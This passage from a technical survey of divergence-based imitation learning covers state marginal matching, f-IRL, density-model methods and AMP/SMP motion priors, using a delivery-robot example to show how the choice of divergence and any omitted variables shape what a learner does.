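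The experiment doesn't test the algebra cleanly. FAIRL's updates don't strictly follow the forward KL, and both adversarial methods practise in the environment while cloning doesn't. The thinned recordings also put cloning at a disadvantage, as the previous section explained. Ghasemipour and colleagues kept the version of each policy that earned the highest true reward in test episodes, which a designer without a reward function couldn't do. All this seems unlikely to account for gaps of several thousand points. The differences between AIRL and FAIRL, however, mean little with only three seeds, and Ghasemipour and colleagues report that either method can come out ahead with enough tuning. Their demonstrators were also trained agents rather than people with several ways of doing a task, so the experiment didn't show which direction of the KL divergence handles varied behaviour better.

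### State marginal matching

AIRL and FAIRL matched state-action pairs in these tests. f-MAX can match states alone by replacing (s, a) with s throughout. Ghasemipour and colleagues point out that this is not strictly imitation, because different policies can have the same state marginal.

Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, came to the same problem from exploration. They wanted an agent that learns to search an environment before it knows its task. Their method minimises the reverse KL between state marginals, which amounts to maximising the average of

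r(s) = log p*(s) − log ρ(s)

This pseudo-reward is positive for states the agent visits too rarely and negative for states it visits too often. It has the same form as AIRL's reward but comes from explicit densities instead of a classifier. The designer therefore has to supply a formula for p*(s), up to a constant factor, whereas f-MAX needs only samples from p*(s).

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward, but this one changes with the policy. Lee and colleagues therefore introduce a density model q(s), a network that estimates how often the agent visits each state, and solve

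max over π, min over q: Σ ρ(s) [log p*(s) − log q(s)]

The sum equals −KL(ρ‖p*) + KL(ρ‖q). The best q is ρ itself, which removes the second term and leaves the original objective. The problem is now a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the density model.

If the policy and the density model each respond only to the other's latest move, the game may never settle. Suppose the target divides an agent's visits equally between a left and a right corridor. The first policy always goes left, so the density model puts nearly all its weight on the left and the pseudo-reward becomes high on the right. The second policy then always goes right, the density model's weight shifts to the right, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. Lee and colleagues saw this oscillation in a small grid world, where the policy and the density model kept switching between the left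 and right halves.

Their remedy is fictitious play, an old method from game theory in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves.

1. Fit the density model to the states visited by all policies so far.
2. Train a new policy on log p*(s) − log q(s), where q is the average of the density models so far.
3. Run the new policy and add its states to the collection.

In the corridor example, the density model is now fitted to data from one policy that went left and one that went right. It assigns half the weight to each side, and the pseudo-reward is zero on both. Only the average of the two policies matches the target, so the method returns the whole collection. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one past policy at random and follows it to the end. The last policy may be a poor match because a fixed reward always has an optimal policy with no randomness,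 and in a predictable environment such a policy takes the same path every time.

A collection of policies that matches the delivery robot's outcomes could contain nine that never collide and one that always does, as could a pool of human operators. Anyone who deployed just one of the policies would then get a different collision rate from the one that training matched.

To simplify their experiments, Lee and colleagues used only the latest density model and sampled ten past policies, favoring recent ones. Uniform sampling worked less well, possibly because the early policies had barely been trained. In a task with several long corridors, their agent explored about 60% of the corridors, while SAC rarely explored more than 20%. The new objective directly rewards variety in states, whereas SAC rewards variety in actions, and random actions tend to cancel out before the agent gets far down a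 corridor.

### Targets drawn by hand

Neither of these state-matching methods needs a demonstrator. For a simulated robot arm with a block on a table, Lee and colleagues wrote the target distribution as the exponential of a weighted sum. It spread the block's position evenly over the table, gave low probability to states with the block on the floor, and favoured small actions and a gripper close to the block. For a three-fingered robot hand that turns a valve, the target was uniform over all valve angles. After about nine hours of training on the physical hand, a policy trained to match this target turned the valve through a wider range than one trained with SAC.

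Ghasemipour and colleagues generated their target state distributions with short Python scripts. A simulated point learned to trace an infinity sign and a spiral, and a simulated arm learned to trace a wave on the surface of an imaginary cylinder. Another arm learned to push a block around a marked region without letting it cross the boundary.

*BRAXLINES* (Gu, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea into a toolkit for "distribution sketching", in which the user chooses a few features of the state and draws a target distribution over them. A four-legged Ant learned to hop when given a target velocity distribution with two peaks.

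A designer who specifies the delivery robot's target distribution by hand, instead of fitting it to recordings, can give collisions almost no probability. Lee and colleagues suggest that a roboticist might do this for dangerous states. But the designer has to think of the dangers. A target over the block's position alone will not stop the arm from hitting the table, whereas careful demonstrators would have shown that the arm should avoid it without anyone having to write that down.

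A designer can also derive the target from the task. Suppose a robot checks one room per episode for a lost parcel, which is in room A with probability 0.9 and room B with probability 0.1. If it always checks room A, it will never find a parcel in room B. If it visits the rooms in proportion to their probabilities, it needs two episodes on average (0.9/0.9 + 0.1/0.1). Lee and colleagues prove that the best target for this kind of search is proportional to the square root of the goal's probability. In this example, the robot would make 75% of its visits to room A and 25% to room B, which lowers the average to 1.6 episodes.

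Drawn targets may also be impossible for any policy to produce. Ghasemipour and colleagues wrote one script for an arm that pushes an object to a goal. It generates points along a line from the arm to the object, then a cluster of points with both at the goal. The script contains no points for the push, so in the target the object jumps from start to goal, while a real arm has to pass through the states in between. They judged the trained arm's behaviour to be far from what reinforcement learning achieves with the task's reward function. They add that a policy may never discover parts of a target that lie far apart. They don't expect this problem with demonstrations, since the demonstrator has already reached every part of the target.

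Unreachable targets also break the discriminator. Lee and colleagues trained GAIL on 10,000 states sampled from a target distribution they had specified, with most of the state variables chosen at random. The discriminator approached perfect accuracy, partly because the learner could never reach some of those states. Limiting the discriminator's input to the object's position or angle made the two sets of states harder to tell apart. They tested their own method on a target with more weight on the left half of the table. The learner ended up about half as far from the target as SAC did, but no method matched it.

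The choice between matching a target and maximising its log-probability is less clear in practice than in theory. Gu and colleagues tested a reward of log p* with no entropy term, which should make the learner collapse onto the target's highest peak. Over ten seeds on Ant, its average distance from the target was 1.83, compared with 2.59 for an AIRL-style reward and 0.80 for a GAIL-style one. It came last on the other two bodies. The AIRL result on Ant varied widely between seeds, so its high average probably reflects unstable training more than a fault in the objective.

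### When the learner can't match the target

The choice of divergence matters most when an exact match is impossible, either because the target is unreachable or because the policy is too simple. Suppose the delivery robot's target is still 0.6 on time, 0.3 late and 0.1 collision, but its controller allows only two policies.

| Learner (on time, late, collision) | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
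|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.066 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.074 |

The forward KL is lower for the robot that collides in 40% of its runs. The other robot is late in only 9% of runs, compared with the target's 30%, and collides in 1%, compared with the target's 10%. Both shortfalls add heavily to its forward KL. The reverse KL is lower for this safer robot, because most of the first robot's reverse KL comes from its 40% collision rate. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also lower for the safer robot, but only narrowly.

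This pattern is general. The forward KL is mode-covering, which means it pushes the learner to put some probability on every mode (peak) of the distribution, even if some spills into the gaps between them. The reverse KL is mode-seeking, which means it lets the learner put its probability on one mode and leave out the rest.

The reverse KL favours safety in the table only because safe runs are the most common. If the demonstrators had collided in 60% of runs and been on time in 10%, the same calculation would favour a robot that collides in 90% of runs (reverse KL 0.23) over one that collides in 30% (0.35). A mode-seeking learner can drop rare flaws, but it will keep and may exaggerate a flaw that most demonstrators share.

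Mode-covering can also produce failures that no demonstrator had. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues describe a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The learner's steering policy is a bell curve of fixed width, so it can't have one peak on each side. Behavioural cloning averages the two safe routes by centring the curve between them, so the car drives into the obstacle. A policy that could represent two peaks would avoid the problem under either direction of the KL.

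In their smallest test, the demonstrator picks action a or b with equal probability and never picks c. The learner can always pick a, always pick b, or use a mixed policy that picks all three. If the mixed policy picks c 98% of the time and a and b 1% each, its forward KL is log 50, or about 3.9, while always picking a has an infinite forward KL because it never picks b. Minimizing the forward KL therefore selects a policy that almost always takes an action the demonstrator never took. The reverse KL is log 2, or about 0.69, for always picking a and infinite for the mixed policy. Always picking a has a lower Jensen-Shannon divergence than the mixed policy only if the mixed policy picks c more than half the time.

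Ke and colleagues found the same split in a grid of nine squares, where the demonstrator goes around an undesirable centre on either side. They computed the exact divergences for every available policy. The best policy under the reverse KL took one of the demonstrated routes, while the best policies under the forward KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence fell between the two routes.

These two toy problems are the paper's only evidence on demonstrations with several modes. Ke and colleagues also ran larger tests on simulated bodies, where the reverse KL did better than GAIL on three bodies and about equally well on three others. But those demonstrations came from trained policies with a single way of moving, and 20% of the learner's training signal was the task's true reward. Their argument for the reverse KL also applies only "when the dominant mode is desirable", which no one can determine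 from the demonstrations alone. They suggest adding outside knowledge where it exists, such as a separate penalty for hitting obstacles.

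## Turning a state distribution into a reward: f-IRL

The state-matching methods of the previous section use rewards that change whenever the policy does. Once the learner matches the target, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, so f-MAX produces a policy but no reward that could train another one. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) produces both. It searches for a fixed reward r(s) that depends only on the state and would lead a new policy, trained from scratch, to reproduce the target state marginal. The target can be a written density or a set of states from a demonstrator.

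### The gradient

f-IRL assumes a learner that maximises its reward plus α times the entropy of its actions, as SAC does approximately. Once fully trained, such a learner follows a trajectory τ = (s₁, …, s_T) with probability proportional to

p(τ) exp( Σₜ r(sₜ) / α )

where p(τ) is the product of the environment's transition probabilities. (This is exact only if every action has a predictable result.) A low α, called the temperature, concentrates the learner on the trajectories with the highest reward.

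Changing the reward changes the trajectories, and with them the learner's state marginal ρ. Ni and colleagues differentiate the divergence through this chain. Their theorem gives its gradient with respect to the parameters of the reward network:

∇D(p*‖ρ) = (1/αT) · cov( Σₜ h(p*(sₜ)/ρ(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇r(sₜ) )

The covariance is over the learner's trajectories. Its first argument measures how much the learner over-visits the states on a trajectory. The chosen divergence determines the function h(u) = f(u) − u f′(u), which decreases as the ratio u = p*/ρ increases.

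| Divergence | h(u) | h at u = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −u | 0 |
| Reverse KL | 1 − log u | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | −log(1 + u) | 0 |

The second argument is how much a trajectory's total reward changes when a parameter rises slightly. If a parameter mainly raises the reward of trajectories through over-visited states, the covariance is positive and gradient descent lowers that parameter. When the distributions match exactly, every ratio is 1, so the first sum is the same for all trajectories, the covariance is zero and the reward stops changing. The sums run over whole trajectories because a reward at one state also affects visits to others. For example, rewarding a robot for reaching the lift also increases its visits to the corridor in front of it.

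If each run of the delivery robot is a single step that ends in one of the three outcomes, α = 1, and each outcome has its own reward, then the forward KL gradient for outcome x reduces to ρ(x) − p*(x). The learner in the example collides in 2% of runs, compared with 10% in the target, and is on time in 68%, compared with 60%. One step of size 1 changes the rewards for on time, late and collision by −0.08, 0 and +0.08. Under the reverse KL, the changes are −0.05, +0.02 and +0.03. Both updates raise the reward for collisions, as matching the target requires. FAIRL penalised collisions in the same situation because it used a function of the ratio directly as the reward, whereas f-IRL uses the ratio only to correct the reward.

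If the three outcomes are equally easy to reach, the rewards settle at log p*(x) plus a constant. With the constant set to zero, they are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. A collision has the lowest reward only because it is the rarest outcome.

### The training loop

The algorithm repeats three steps.

1. Train the policy on the current reward with SAC and record its trajectories.
2. Estimate p*/ρ at the states on those trajectories. With a written density, fit a density model to the learner's states and divide the formula by it. With samples, train a discriminator D to separate the demonstrator's states from the learner's, and use D/(1 − D).
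3. Compute the covariance and adjust the reward network by gradient descent.

The theorem requires a fully trained policy in every round, which would be slow, so Ni and colleagues continue from the previous round's policy and train it for only ten more episodes. Early in training, the learner is nowhere near the demonstrator's states, so the covariance provides little guidance. When they have complete demonstrator trajectories rather than just individual states, they therefore compute the covariance over an equal mixture of learner and demonstrator trajectories. This biases the gradient until the two distributions agree.

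A written target doesn't have to sum to one under the reverse KL. Multiplying p* by a constant c subtracts log c from every h, which shifts the first sum equally for all trajectories and leaves the covariance unchanged. The designer can therefore give relative weights, such as 6 for one region and 4 for another. Under the forward KL, the constant multiplies the whole gradient, so it affects only the step size. The Jensen-Shannon divergence needs a normalised density.

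Ni and colleagues tested f-IRL on target densities written as formulas for the fingertip position of a two-jointed arm. The first target was a bell curve around one goal, and the second had two bell curves around two goals. f-IRL came closer to these targets than the other methods, whose training was unstable. But the test favoured f-IRL, because the other methods are designed to use samples from the target, which Ni and colleagues had to approximate by reweighting the learner's own states.

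### Results with trained demonstrators

In the tests with samples, the demonstrators were SAC agents controlling four simulated bodies. The table gives the learner's return as a fraction of the demonstrator's, averaged over three seeds, for 1, 4 and 16 recorded trajectories.

| Body | Cloning | f-MAX, reverse KL | Maximum entropy IRL | f-IRL, forward KL | f-IRL, reverse KL | f-IRL, Jensen-Shannon |
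|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0, 0.13, 0.16 | 0.94, 0.93, 0.91 | 0.93, 0.92, 0.94 | 0.93, 0.90, 0.93 | 0.93, 0.92, 0.93 | 0.92, 0.93, 0.94 |
| Walker | 0, 0.05, 0.08 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.47 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.91 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.89, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.89, 0.92, 0.88 |
| HalfCheetah | 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.71, 0.41, 0.65 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.91 | 0.94, 0.97, 0.94 | 0.95, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.93, 0.98, 0.94 |
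| Ant | 0, 0.22, 0.47 | 0.60, 0.65, 0.62 | 0.54, 0.71, 0.81 | 0.82, 0.83, 0.84 | 0.63, 0.82, 0.81 | 0.77, 0.81, 0.73 |

The clearest differences are on Ant, where f-IRL with the forward KL reaches 0.82 to 0.84, f-MAX 0.60 to 0.65 and cloning 0 to 0.47. Some of the lead over f-MAX may come from the set-up. With four Ant trajectories, the same reward formula produced scores of about 6,000 for Ghasemipour and colleagues but about 3,800 for Ni and colleagues. Ni and colleagues gave the discriminator only states, and they averaged scores over the last tenth of training instead of reporting the best policy's score. They also found f-MAX extremely sensitive to its settings.

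Ni and colleagues also note that the method Ghasemipour and colleagues call AIRL is not the original AIRL. It has an ordinary discriminator and minimises the reverse KL. The original builds its discriminator in a special form and, by Ni and colleagues' analysis, does not minimise the reverse KL. In their tests, the original scored 0.19 on HalfCheetah and about zero on the other bodies, even after much tuning.

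Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2008, does almost as well as f-IRL on three of the bodies. It looks for the reward that makes the recorded trajectories most likely. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) argues that f-IRL with a KL divergence does essentially the same thing, and in the one-step robot example the older method's gradient is identical to f-IRL's under the forward KL. The older method falls behind on Ant with one trajectory, but its return there was 3,179 with a standard deviation of 2,721. With three seeds, a spread that large probably means at least one run failed outright.

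None of these scores shows what happens when the demonstrations are poor. The demonstrators were close to optimal, and Ni and colleagues picked their best trajectories, so a learner that scored near 1 both imitated well and ran well. If the demonstrator often fell, a perfect imitator would fall just as often and still score 1. A learner that scored 1.2 would run better than the demonstrator but imitate it less faithfully.

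### Reusing the reward

To test the learned rewards, Ni and colleagues used them to train SAC policies from scratch. With rewards learned from a single recorded trajectory, and averaging over the three divergences, these policies reached 0.93 of the demonstrator's return on Hopper, 0.88 on Walker, 1.02 on HalfCheetah and 0.82 on Ant, which is about what the original policies achieved. Rewards from maximum entropy IRL did about as well, with 0.93, 0.92, 0.96 and 0.79 in the same order.

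A reusable reward also passes flaws on to every policy trained with it. The robot's learned rewards are −0.51 for being on time, −1.20 for being late and −2.30 for colliding, so each new policy trained at the same temperature collides in 10% of runs. Halving α squares the three probabilities before renormalising, which gives 78% on time, 20% late and 2% collisions. A designer can reduce rare flaws by retraining at a lower temperature, but this makes common flaws more common.

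Another test reused the learned reward to train an agent with a different body. The demonstrator was a four-legged Ant running forward, and the new learner was an Ant with two legs shrunk and disabled. A policy copied from GAIL scored −30. A policy trained on f-IRL's reward scored 141, compared with 146 for maximum entropy IRL and 316 for training on the true reward. The disabled Ant learned to crawl, using its two disabled legs as supports. With more demonstrations, the best f-IRL seed reached 233.

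Ni and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such transfer. If the demonstrator optimises a reward that depends only on the state, f-IRL can recover that reward up to a constant, under mild conditions on the environment. The reward then still suits a learner with a different body, even if that learner can't match how often the demonstrator visits each state. If the target distribution wasn't derived from a reward, the learned reward depends more on the environment. When Ni and colleagues asked for equal visits to every part of a square room, the learned reward rose with distance from the starting corner, because distant places are harder to reach. If the agent started elsewhere, the same reward would no longer produce equal visits. It was still useful for exploration. Without it, SAC always ended up at one of two nearer goals worth a tenth of the real one. Adding it in a form that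 leaves the best policy unchanged helped SAC reach the real goal.

### Unsafe states as zero density

Ni and colleagues suggest that in safety-critical work it may be easier to specify that the demonstrator never visits certain states than to tune a penalty for violations. They ran no experiment on this, but a small calculation shows that whether it holds depends on which divergence is used. Suppose a robot should spend 60% of its time in a corridor, 40% in a lobby and none on an unsafe loading ramp. One learner splits its time between the corridor and lobby in the right ratio but spends a tenth of its total time on the ramp. Another never visits the ramp but spends too much time in the corridor.

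| Learner (corridor, lobby, ramp) | Forward KL | Jensen-Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.54, 0.36, 0.10) | 0.105 | 0.036 | infinite |
| (0.85, 0.15, 0) | 0.183 | 0.040 | 0.149 |

The forward KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence are both lower for the learner that uses the ramp. The forward KL averages over the target's states, so it leaves out the ramp. Its value of 0.105 comes from the corridor and lobby each losing a tenth of their visits, and would be the same if the learner spent that time anywhere else outside the target. The Jensen-Shannon divergence does count the ramp, but it can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, even for a learner that never leaves the ramp. (Ni and colleagues omit a factor of one half, which doubles the Jensen-Shannon values.) Of the three, only the reverse KL becomes infinite when the learner visits a state that has zero probability under the target.

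An infinite penalty is unusable in practice. A policy that samples its actions from a bell curve will occasionally step on the ramp, and training can't rank policies if they all have infinite divergence. Replacing the zero with one in a million lowers the first learner's reverse KL to about 1.06, which still puts the safe learner ahead. But the penalty for stepping on the ramp is now finite, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

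f-IRL's reward network sets such a price as well, because Ni and colleagues limit its output to between −10 and 10. Suppose the ramp has a reward of −10, the area behind it 10 and the safe area 0. One step across the ramp and two steps behind it earn 10 in total, while three safe steps earn nothing. The price can fall further when f-IRL's reward is only one term among several. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses f-IRL with the reverse KL as a baseline, keeps the same limits and adds the result to a separate reward. The best weight for f-IRL's term was 0.01 on HalfCheetah and Ant, so the term could never go below −0.1 there.

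### Gaps in the recordings

Someone who writes a target density by hand can mark the ramp as forbidden because they know it is dangerous, but recordings don't show why a place went unvisited. The demonstrators may have avoided the stairs because a robot would fall down them, and skipped the storeroom because nobody ordered anything from it that week. Both places have zero recorded visits, so using the reverse KL would make both forbidden.

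Smoothing can even reverse the order of the two, so that the edge of the stairs counts as almost normal and the harmless storeroom as out of bounds. A kernel density estimate spreads each recorded position over the area around it. If the weight drops in proportion to the square of the distance and reaches zero at 50 centimetres, a position recorded 25 centimetres from the edge gives the edge 75% of the density it gives its own spot. It gives a storeroom five metres away none. A smaller spread puts less density on the edge, but it also leaves more of the ordinary floor between recorded positions with none.

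More recordings of the same kind don't solve this, since careful demonstrators will never step onto the stairs and may never need the storeroom. Telling the two apart requires other information, such as a map of hazards, recordings labelled as unsafe, or a limit on which states the learner may enter.

### Fitting the density first

When f-IRL works from samples, it must retrain its discriminator in every round. In *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2020) fit a density q(s, a) to the demonstrator's state-action pairs once, before any policy training. They then use log q as a fixed reward and add a bonus for spreading out over states and actions. If the density were accurate and the bonus were the full entropy of the occupancy measure, this would minimise the reverse KL. That entropy is hard to compute, so they maximise a lower bound on it, which combines the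 randomness of the policy's actions with how well each state predicts the next.

Kim and colleagues gave each learner one complete recording from a trained agent. With an energy-based density model, which needs no normalising constant, the learner's return was 4,293 on Ant against the demonstrator's 4,362, and 5,305 on the humanoid against 5,417. GAIL reached 2,299 and 204 with the same data. Another density model, which predicts the state's numbers one after another, did well on the other four bodies but scored only 555 on Ant, where the learner was converging on false peaks in the estimated density. A method that estimates the density first can therefore reward the learner for reaching states that the model wrongly rates as likely. A discriminator would probably catch this error, since it is also trained on the learner's behaviour and could learn to distinguish states at a false peak from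 the demonstrator's.

Kim and colleagues also varied the weight on the bonus term that depends on how well states predict each other. On HalfCheetah, where the demonstrator's return was 4,142, they measured how much the learner's action probabilities differed from the demonstrator's.

| Weight | Return | Difference from demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5,697 | 0.32 |
| 0.005 | 4,511 | 0.17 |
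| 0.1 | 103 | 1.41 |

With the lowest weight, the learner ran faster than the demonstrator but imitated it less well. It concentrated on the peak of the density, and on this body the density was higher at higher speeds because the demonstrator ran fast most of the time. The evidence objective produces this narrowing, which helped here because the demonstrator's most common behaviour was good.

*Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues, 2022) fits a different density, the probability of the next state given the current one. Its target therefore includes the order of states, which a state marginal leaves out. If a state records only position, a robot that circles a table clockwise has the same state marginal as one that circles anticlockwise, but its transitions are different. The method minimises the reverse KL between distributions over whole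 state trajectories. It needs no recorded actions, though it does learn a model of how the learner's actions change the state. It cuts off log-probabilities at −15, so the penalty for a transition absent from the demonstrations is again finite.

f-IRL has the advantage of estimating its own divergence during training. Boborzi and colleagues chose the best version of each policy by each method's own measure, without using the true reward. For f-IRL, that measure was the estimated Jensen-Shannon divergence, and f-IRL's results varied widely between runs. Boborzi and colleagues' own method matched or beat the alternatives in nearly every setting, with exceptions on the humanoid and Walker for some numbers of recordings. It was still competitive when they chose versions by the true reward instead. The comparison suggests that f-IRL's weakness lies partly in the difficulty of deciding when to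 stop training.

### Updating the policy directly

A designer who needs only a policy can skip learning a reward. *f-Policy Gradients* (Agarwal, Stone and colleagues, 2023) uses the gradient of the divergence to update the policy's parameters directly. The formula has the same structure as f-IRL's, with the summed gradients of log π(a | s) in place of the summed reward gradients. Actions that lead to over-visited states become less likely. Unlike a reward, the resulting policy can't be transferred to another body, and each update needs data from the current policy or a recent one.

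Agarwal and colleagues train an agent to reach a goal, so their target distribution puts all its weight on one state. Zero density then means only that a state isn't the goal. The agent has to cross such states on its way, so the reverse KL is infinite for every policy and can't identify the best one. The forward KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence remain finite, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that minimising either produces an optimal policy for the goal. In their mazes, however, the reverse KL worked best once they replaced the zeros with a small positive number. (They call it the forward KL, because they write the two distributions in the opposite order.) The reverse KL rewards the agent for spreading out over states, which helps it find a distant goal.

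*Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the same h as f-IRL to update a policy that steers an image generator. Real images with added noise provide the part of the target that specifies what the pictures should look like at each noise level. The designers decide how much of the generator's time each level should take, since finished images contain no information about that.

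## Matching some variables and leaving others free: motion priors

A designer who matches states has to decide what a state includes. If the delivery robot's state leaves out doors, its divergence from the demonstrators is the same whether or not it closes them. Animators leave variables out on purpose, because they want a simulated character to move like the actors they recorded but go wherever a game requires. *AMP* (adversarial motion priors; Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) does this by matching the style of the actors' movement and using a separate reward to determine the rest.

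### The style reward

The recordings are motion clips, either captured from actors or drawn by animators, and they contain no actions. AMP trains a discriminator to tell the clips from the character's own movement. Its input is a set of features from two consecutive moments:

- the linear and angular velocity of the pelvis
- the rotation of each joint
- the velocity of each joint
- the positions of the hands and feet

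All of these are relative to the character's own position and facing direction. The discriminator can therefore distinguish walking from running, but not walking north from walking east. It has no information about where the character is, or about the ball that the character must dribble in one of the tasks.

The discriminator learns to output 1 for the clips and −1 for the character by minimising

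Σ p*(x) (D(x) − 1)² + Σ ρ(x) (D(x) + 1)²

where x is the pair of feature sets. Peng and colleagues chose squared errors to keep the discriminator's output from flattening out, as it can in GAIL. They also penalise steep slopes in D around the clips. Without this penalty, performance fluctuated widely during training and the finished movement had visible flaws. The style reward is

r_style = max( 0, 1 − 0.25 (D(x) − 1)² )

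With the best possible discriminator, this equals 1 − (ρ/(p* + ρ))². Suppose the clips show walking 70% of the time and running 30%, while the character only walks. Walking then earns 0.65 and running would earn 1, so the policy updates favour running. If the character matched the clips' proportions exactly, both would earn 0.75.

The character's total reward is half the style reward plus half a task reward, such as one for moving at a requested speed. An exact match is therefore no longer the goal, and a large enough gain in task reward can outweigh unnatural movement. Switching from a movement with a style reward of 0.75 to one with a style reward of 0 reduces the style half of the total by 0.375 per step. The character gains overall if the switch raises the task reward by more than 0.75 per step.

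### What the characters learned

Peng and colleagues also trained characters on the task rewards alone. These characters reached comparable task scores but moved far less naturally. The task rewards left the style of movement free, so training produced movements that an actor would not choose.

The clips in turn limit which tasks the character can do. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to move in a given direction at a given speed. The table shows its average score, out of 1, with different sets of clips.

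| Clips | Requested speed (m/s) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, jogging and running | 1 to 5 | 0.90 |
| Running only | 1 to 5 | 0.63 |
| Walking only | 1 to 5 | 0.46 |
| Stealthy walk | 1 | 0.89 |
| Zombie walk | 1 | 0.94 |

Speed is a matched feature, so the character trained only on walking clips kept walking when the task required a sprint. Direction is not matched, so the task reward could set it without hurting the style. A single 18-second clip was enough for the zombie walk.

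The order of movements over longer periods is also free, because the discriminator compares only consecutive moments. In another task, the character had to hit a distant target. Each clip showed only walking or only punching, but the character learned to walk up to the target and punch it. With clips of people getting up from the ground, it also learned to roll as it fell forwards so that it could get up faster, although none of the clips showed this roll.

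This freedom can cause failures when there is no task reward to constrain what the character does. Peng and colleagues trained characters to imitate 20 single clips on the style reward alone and compared them with an older method that follows a clip pose by pose. The older method came closer to the clip in 18 cases, though usually by only a few centimetres per joint. On the front flip, AMP's character never flipped, and shuffled forwards to avoid falling. When Peng and colleagues removed the velocity features, a character that should have rolled along the ground held a fixed pose there instead. Two consecutive poses should be enough to work out the velocity, so velocity was still matched in principle, but the discriminator didn't make enough use of this information.

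When trained on large and varied sets of clips, AMP's characters tended to imitate only a few of the behaviours. The reward should counteract this, as the walking and running example shows, but only if the policy tries the missing behaviours often enough to collect the higher reward.

### Priors that stay frozen

AMP has to train a new discriminator for every policy, so its users have to keep the original clips. Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remove this requirement in *SMP* (score-matching motion priors). They train a diffusion model on the clips once, before training any policy. The model learns to predict the random noise added to a recorded movement. To score a new movement, the method adds noise to it and checks how well the model predicts that noise. The error is small if the movement resembles the clips.

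*Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026), which builds on this method, defines the reward as the exponential of minus a constant times the mean error over three noise levels, with each error first divided by its running average so that all levels count comparably. Noise helps because it spreads the recorded movements over a wider area, so the model can still guide the character when it moves quite unlike any actor.

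Mu and colleagues report movement comparable in quality to that of the best adversarial methods. They trained one model on 100 styles and turned it into 100 separate priors without using the data again. They also combined styles to produce ones that weren't in the data. A designer can therefore choose part of the target after the demonstrations have been recorded.

A frozen prior does not estimate how often the learner does something. If the character only ever walks, AMP lowers the reward for walking, but a frozen prior keeps giving the same reward. Mu and colleagues describe their objective as minimising a KL divergence, but it applies to one noisy movement at a time, and the spread of that noise is fixed, so it does not favour variety across movements. The reward is therefore closer to the evidence objective from the first section, which narrows behaviour to the most common kind, than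 to a divergence from the actors' whole repertoire.

Both kinds of prior also fail to account for the character's situation. A character could crouch as often as the actors did, but do so in open halls instead of under low beams. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* addresses this by adding a small trainable network to the frozen model. The network receives the character's context and learns from the recorded movements, weighted by their relevance to that context.

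### The chain rule

The cost of leaving a variable out has an exact formula for the KL divergence. Let x be the matched variables and y the unmatched ones. Then

KL(p*(x, y)‖ρ(x, y)) = KL(p*(x)‖ρ(x)) + Σ p*(x) KL(p*(y|x)‖ρ(y|x))

This is the chain rule that separated states from actions in an earlier section. The full divergence is the divergence on x plus the average divergence of y given x. An objective that matches x alone drops the second term. The reverse KL splits in the same way, except that it averages over the learner's x. Other f-divergences don't split this way, but for all of them the divergence on x is at most the divergence on x and y together.

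Suppose the demonstrators who steer the delivery robot close doors behind them 95% of the time, whatever the outcome of the run. The learner matches their outcomes exactly, with 60% of runs on time, 30% late and 10% in a collision, but closes doors only 5% of the time. The first term is zero. The second is

0.95 log(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.95) = 2.65

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. None of these 2.65 nats enters an objective on delivery outcomes, so the learner counts as a perfect imitator. More recordings of outcomes wouldn't change that.

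### What settles a free variable

How often the robot closes doors still depends on other factors, which may include springs on the doors or an entropy bonus in training. Suppose the robot can choose among 20 actions after passing through a door, only one of which closes it, and the choice affects nothing else that training rewards. The bonus is highest when all 20 are equally likely, so the robot closes the door 5% of the time. If its designers had merged the other 19 actions into a single "move on" action, the rate would be 50%.

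Entropy bonuses are common but not universal. GAIL's objective has one, whereas AMP's policies add random variation to each joint, whose size Peng and colleagues fixed by hand.

Without a bonus, a robot that starts as a behavioural clone of the demonstrators closes 95% of doors at first and may keep doing so, because the outcome objective doesn't favour any particular rate. Updates meant for other behaviour can still change the rate. A designer can also determine whether the robot closes doors by adding a reward, just as AMP adds task rewards.

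In all these cases the objective does not depend on what the robot does with the doors. But if closing doors affects an outcome that the objective does measure, training can push door-closing to an extreme. Suppose the learner's motors are slower than those of the demonstrators' robot. It is on time in 60% of runs if it leaves the door open and in 45% if it stops to close it, with collisions at 10% either way. If it closes doors as often as the demonstrators did, it is on time in about 46% of runs, and its reverse KL on outcomes is 0.048 nats. If it never closes a door, its outcomes match the demonstrators' exactly and the divergence is zero. Training will therefore drive door-closing to zero to remove a divergence of 0.048 nats. If the objective included the doors, never closing them would add 3.0 nats.

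Matching would push a faster robot in the opposite direction. Without matching, the robot might be late in only 10% of runs, so it would have to waste time to reach the demonstrators' 30%. It could do this by closing every door or by standing still in a corridor.

### Omitted attributes under maximisation

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies systems that maximise a score with omitted variables. In the model, people want more of several attributes of the world, but the score, or proxy, covers only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so once it runs out, one attribute can increase only if another decreases.

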